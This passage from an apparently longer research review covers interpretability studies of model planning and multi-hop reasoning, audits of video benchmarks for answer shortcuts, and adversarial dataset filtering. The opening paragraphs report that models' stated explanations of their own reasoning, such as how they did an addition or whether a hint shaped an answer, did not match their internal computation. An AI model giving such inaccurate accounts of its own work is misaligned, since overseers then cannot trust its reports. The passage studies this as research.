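In the two models that Guo and colleagues tested further, a hint still made an option more likely when the prompt stated that the hint's source was never right, even though such a hint is evidence against the option. The models could use explicit negative evidence, since they chose (C) less often when told that the answer was *not* (C). But they apparently failed to infer from the source's record that the hinted option was wrong.

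### Intermediate facts inside a network

A model's account of its own method can be wrong even when nobody has planted a hint. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the 1. Inside the network, they instead found one pathway that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit.

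To study how a language model reaches its answers, researchers built a second network that approximates the model with about 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt to form a hypothesis about how the original model reached its answer. They then tested the hypothesis by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

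One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California.

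"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore used the two-step inference through Texas and the shortcut at the same time, so asking which of the two produced an answer can be a mistake.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied whether the model, when writing a rhyming couplet, chooses a rhyme first and writes the second line to lead up to it, or looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

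When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The model also changed the earlier words in the line, so a line about light "illuminating the peaceful night" became one about "the path of a lone white rabbit". In the rabbit couplet, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other point in the line.

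This is good evidence of planning in a limited sense, because the model selected an endpoint and then words that would lead to it. But the model planned only one line ahead, and the experiment doesn't show that it compared where different openings would lead, as a good Sokoban player must.

It is also unclear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plan. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly present successes. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude because they don't have its weights.

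Later studies used open models and larger samples. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering a model towards a noun that starts with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. This effect appeared in all 23 models, but choosing the right article requires planning only about a word ahead.

Planning a whole line seems to require a larger model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering the rhyme changed the earlier words of the line in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it changed them no more than random sampling did. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) finds, across 8,640 lines, that small open models chose the rhyme only when they reached it. Changing the activations at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The intervention was strong enough to detect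 an effect, because it strongly affected the next word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared models from three families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier could detect the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But replacing those activations changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Information can therefore be present at one point in a network without affecting the answer from there. Likewise, the classifiers that Sethuraman and colleagues trained on video models show what information is available but not whether the model uses it.

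An experimenter could use similar interventions on the matched Blocksworld problems. If a model chooses a later move before it makes the first one, changing its representation of the later move should sometimes change the first. The experimenter must leave the representation of the goal unchanged, because even a program that never looks ahead uses the goal to choose its moves.

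## Auditing and filtering whole benchmarks

A video benchmark can pass one diagnostic and fail another, so an audit runs several on the same questions. The questions may be impossible to answer without the video but easy from a single frame, or they may ask about the order of events while the wording of one option gives the answer away. In Video-Index (October 2026), Song and colleagues audited 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't need sound, using about 300 questions from most of them.

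### Five levels of access

One auditing method uses "attackers", which are models or programs that try to answer without the tested ability, and sorts them into five levels by how much of the item they receive. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where an attacker does nearly as well as a model with the full video.

| Level | What the attackers do | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pick the most common answer position, or have Claude Opus 5 read the options alone | 17 |
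| Question text | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 5 read the question and options | 13 |
| Other items | Use the answers to other questions, for example by copying the answer to a very similar one | 5 |
| Frame | Gemini gets one frame, or Opus 5 reads separate captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | Gemini and Qwen3-VL-8B get 32 shuffled frames, or one continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | – | 38 |

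Some of the cues are easy to spot. One question asks which expert comment fits a clip of a basketball shot. Four of the options refer to "the player" and the correct one to "the participant". Opus 5 picked it without the question or the clip, and it chose correctly for 240 of the 300 questions from that benchmark. Another benchmark asks the same question, with the same six options and the same answer, about a three-minute video and an hour-long one, so a program that copies earlier answers will get the second one right.

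In one NExT-QA question, a blade stops moving, and the possible causes listed are a baby, a missing battery, a man, a lady and a girl. The captions describe a man with a small drone and don't mention a baby, a lady or a girl. Opus 5 correctly chose the man.

### When a benchmark breaks

The exploitability of a benchmark is the largest margin over chance that any attacker reaches:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{a}\,\text{accuracy}(a) - c$$

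Here $c$ is chance accuracy, and $a$ runs over the attackers at one level and all the levels below it. Let $s^{*}$ be the score of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which normally gets 32 frames in order. The benchmark breaks at the first level where, in percentage points,

$$\varepsilon \ge s^{*} - c - 5$$

Because chance is also subtracted from $\varepsilon$, the rule reduces to whether any attacker scores within five points of the reference model. Five points is about the margin of error for a score on 300 questions.

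A hypothetical benchmark with four answer options has a chance score of 25%. If its reference score is 70%, it breaks when exploitability reaches 70 − 25 − 5 = 40 points.

| Level | Best score among the new attackers (%) | Exploitability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 38 | 13 |
| Question text | 54 | 29 |
| Other items | 50 | 29 |
| Frame | 66 | 41 |
| Order | 68 | 43 |

Exploitability doesn't fall at the third level, because the attackers from the second level still count. The benchmark breaks at the frame level, where exploitability first passes 40. If the best attacker there had scored 64% instead of 66%, the benchmark would have broken at the order level, so a few questions can change the level at which a benchmark breaks.

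A benchmark can break without containing a shortcut if the reference model does poorly on it. If the reference model had scored only 29%, the threshold would be −1 point, and random guessing would break the benchmark. Song and colleagues report that option-level breaks are especially common where the reference score is close to chance. Some of those 17 benchmarks may be too hard for Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames.

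Breaks caused by captions also need care because they show that a strong model can manage with a written description, but not that one frame is enough. Captions of 32 frames cover the whole video and, if listed in order, also show what happened first. The model that reads them, Opus 5, may also be better at reasoning than the reference model. On nine benchmarks, it scored higher from the captions than Gemini did from the video.

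### What the audit found

In all, an attacker can break 35 of the 115 benchmarks without any video frames. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of four traffic-accident benchmarks, found that removing the video consistently improved model accuracy on one of them.

On the 51 benchmarks with both order-level tests, models kept a median 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they had only a tenth of the video. Like the ratios in Ahn and colleagues' shuffle tests, these percentages understate the losses because they don't correct for chance. The results for 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning are more informative. On six of them, models kept over 90% of their accuracy after shuffling. But only seven of the 15 had passed the earlier levels, which check for easier shortcuts, and six of those seven did depend on order, since models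 lost at least a quarter of their accuracy after shuffling.

Models can do well without any visual input on 19% of benchmarks released through 2024 and 34% of those released in 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues link this increase to language models, which now often write or refine the questions and answers and may make it possible to infer the answer from the text.

The evidence for a rise is fairly weak. 5 of 26 older benchmarks break, compared with 30 of 89 newer ones, so four more breaks among the older ones would have erased the difference. Still, the pattern fits the explanation. About 15% of benchmarks break at the option level in both periods, so the whole rise comes from question text and other items, which break 1 older benchmark and 17 newer ones. Leaks into training data are a less likely cause, since older benchmarks have had more time to leak. A direct test would compare questions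 written by people with questions written by language models about the same videos.

The 38 unbroken benchmarks were tested only against these attackers. Some of them might be broken by a stronger model at any level, or by a single-frame attacker that chose its frame as carefully as the atemporal probe does.

### How luck affects an audit

In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) audited individual questions, as VBenchComp had done, but with more tests. They ran six tests on 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks. One test removed the video, and two replaced it with a transcript of its sound or with captions. The other three used the middle frame, shuffled frames, or a CLIP model that matched separate frames to the text. Three models took each test, and a question counted as having a shortcut if all three answered it correctly in the same test. After some corrections by hand, they removed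 54% of the questions and kept 11,332.

The requirement that all three models agree makes a great difference. When one correct answer was enough, an average of 92.7% of questions counted as solvable. But six tests with three models give 18 attempts at each question. If every attempt were a random guess among four options, at least one would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.75^{18} \approx 0.99$$

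The 92.7% is therefore almost uninformative. Under the stricter rule, random guessing would flag only about 9% of questions, since three guesses are all correct one time in 64 and there are six tests. Models tend to make the same guesses, so guessing may flag more than 9%, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 54%.

The researchers also rechecked 1,758 questions that only the shuffle test had flagged. They restored 804 of them because they judged that the questions did require order. One asks what a baseball umpire did after the second ball, and the answer is that he got down on one knee. Three models had found this answer from shuffled frames, perhaps because none of the other options appeared in the clip.

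*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) settles such cases the other way. If its reference model, GPT-4o, can answer a question from shuffled frames, the question doesn't require order, even if its wording implies that it does. That is the better rule, provided the model didn't just guess correctly. To guard against luck, the benchmark presents each question five times with the options rearranged and counts it as answerable only if GPT-4o is right every time. Random guessing would meet this standard on one four-option question in 1,024, on average.

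This strictness causes errors in the other direction. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time on shuffled frames will be right five times in a row only 59% of the time, so the procedure can label the question as requiring frame order even though the model nearly always answers correctly without it.

### Training a model on the test set

A blind baseline shows what a model can already answer without the video, but not what it could learn to answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, measure this in four steps:

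1. They divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. They train Qwen2-7B, a language model, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images or videos.
3. They test it on the fifth part, and repeat the process until every part has been the test.
4. They subtract the score that the same model reached before this training.

Training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos of indoor scenes, and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench, which uses still images. The patterns are often simple. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether a set of books or another object is closer, and the books are closer in 60 of them.

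Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions with images, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Success on MMMU seems to come mainly from what a model already knows. Benchmarks with similar blind scores can also differ greatly in what a model can learn from them. Before training, Qwen2-7B was close to chance on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

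Models don't normally see a test's correct answers, so these gains don't measure how much existing models exploit such patterns. But a model can learn the same patterns from similar training data. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that applied VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first figure could have mistaken it for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

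They then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, using hand-written rules to find predictable answers. After this, the trained model scored 16.7 points higher with the video than without it, up from 12.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. On MMMU, where they had found little to learn, their method did no better than random removal.

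### What a filter leaves behind

Song and colleagues filtered their questions much more aggressively. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on each question with the text, with the options alone and with one frame. They also tested the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B with 32 frames, first in order and then shuffled. They discarded a question if either model answered it correctly in any of these tests, which removed 76% of the distinct questions.

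It would be a mistake to conclude that 76% of the questions had shortcuts. One of the five attempts used ordinary frames in the right order, so the filter also removed questions that need the video but are easy. Luck removed others. Five random guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer with probability

$$1 - 0.75^{5} \approx 0.76$$

The exact match is a coincidence, since the number of options varies and the models' answers are related. Still, a filter like this can discard many sound questions.

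From the survivors, Song and colleagues selected the 840 hardest questions whose answers had passed a check.

| Accuracy on the 840 questions (%) | With the video | Without the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6 | 24.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3 | 18.7 |
| People | 55.0 | 17.5 |

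Random guessing would score 20% if every question had five options. Qwen3-VL-8B does far worse without the video because the filter removed the questions it had answered from text. Similarly, the atemporal probe fell to chance on the hard questions it had helped to select. Molmo2-8B wasn't used in the filtering but still scores below 20%, probably because similar models make similar mistakes. One remaining question uses a reversed clip of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis, and all nine open models chose the forward version. It's a good question, but a test made up of such questions exaggerates how often these models fail on ordinary video.

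GPT-6 Astra's score rises by 60.6 points when it gets the video, so most of these questions must have a correct answer that the video supports. The others are harder to judge, because filtering tends to concentrate errors in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the filter tends to keep the question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers, and a filter removes 80% of the sound questions but only 30% of the faulty ones. That leaves 190 sound questions and 35 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 16%.

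Song and colleagues had Opus 5 check the official answers against the frames, which should have caught many errors. But this check favours questions on which Opus 5 agrees with the answer key, and Opus 5 then took the test. The advantage wasn't enough to put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra. People's score of 55% could reflect remaining errors or just very tedious questions. One question, about a video of roughly five minutes, asks how many price tags a shopper has touched since closing a drawer. None of the systems tested got it right.

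Lim and colleagues' filtered set has similar problems. They conclude that leading models barely beat random guessing on it, but they had used several of the models they tested to do the filtering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they had not used for filtering, scored 46.7%, compared with 25.6% for random guessing.

A different experiment gives better evidence that their filter worked. For some questions, the researchers knew which part of the video contained the evidence. When they showed Eagle2.5, an open model, only that part, its score rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on questions that had survived the filter and from 78.0% to 80.8% on questions the filter had removed. The removed questions left less room for improvement, but the change still eliminated about a quarter of the errors on the surviving questions and only about an eighth on the removed ones.

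Designers can also avoid selecting for difficulty. *DementiaCare-Bench* keeps a question only if GPT-4o can answer it reliably under at least one condition. This should remove most questions whose official answers are wrong, but it also removes every question beyond GPT-4o's ability. *STRAND* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) publishes baselines next to its results. Its main score gives credit for a question only if the model also answers all the supporting yes-or-no questions correctly. Always choosing the most common answer scores 19.1%, a predictor with only the question scores 21.4%, and one with captions scores 31.2%. Readers can compare a video model's score with 31.2% instead of zero.

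### Adversarial filtering of text datasets

Language researchers used models to filter datasets before most of these video audits. Brown and colleagues describe how SWAG and HellaSwag replaced machine-written wrong endings that a classifier could easily reject. WinoGrande, a commonsense dataset, used AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the examples they predict most reliably, and repeats the process on the rest.

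*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested a version of AFLite with 18 models. Filtering made the evaluation sets harder, but it also changed the ranking of the models, and examples on which human annotators disagreed remained a concern. In a smaller experiment, datasets collected to defeat a particular model seemed to reduce that model's performance more than that of others, which would make comparing it with a rival unfair.

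Filters also go out of date. HellaSwag's wrong endings fooled classifiers in 2019, but two years later Gopher could often reject them without seeing the description. GoldenSwag's stricter selection lowered the scores prompted models got this way, but a small model trained to answer without the question could still do so.

### A ladder for reasoning benchmarks

The same five levels could test a benchmark of written reasoning problems. One such problem might be "Anna is older than Ben. Ben is older than Chloe. Who is oldest?", with the options Anna, Ben and Chloe.

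| Level | What the attacker gets | How it might find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The three names | Picks the first name in the alphabet |
| Question text | The names and "Who is oldest?" | Guesses what the missing facts probably were |
| Other items | Similar puzzles with answers | Learns that the first person mentioned is usually the oldest |
| Part of the facts | One well-chosen premise | Uses "Anna is older than Ben" to rule out Ben and guess Anna |
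| Fixed procedure | The whole puzzle, but only a simple rule for solving it | Picks the person who never comes after "older than" |

The first three levels need little change, and researchers have already run most of them separately on text. The fourth replaces the single frame with a single premise, and the attacker should be allowed to choose which one.

The last level needs the most change. Shuffling wouldn't work as an attack on puzzles like this one, although it would on problems such as the cup swaps. A better attacker is a program that follows a fixed rule, like the table-first program in Blocksworld. The rule in the table always finds the oldest person in a complete chain of ages, but it can't find the second oldest. If that rule solved most of a benchmark, the designers would know they needed more varied questions. A model that answers without a chain of thought would be a poor attacker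 here, because a strong model may work through the steps internally.

Memorisation needs a separate test, such as cutting each problem short or changing a number, because a model that remembers the answer can succeed at any level of the ladder. Proof problems have no answer options and no useful chance accuracy, so their ladder would start at a higher level.

The rule for deciding whether a benchmark is broken could also miss a large shortcut. With Gopher as both attacker and reference model, PIQA's exploitability from the options alone is 23.2 points. The threshold is 80.5 − 50 − 5 = 25.5, so PIQA would not count as broken, even though Gopher keeps about three quarters of its score above chance when it sees only the options. A benchmark's designers should publish its exploitability at each level as well as whether it broke.
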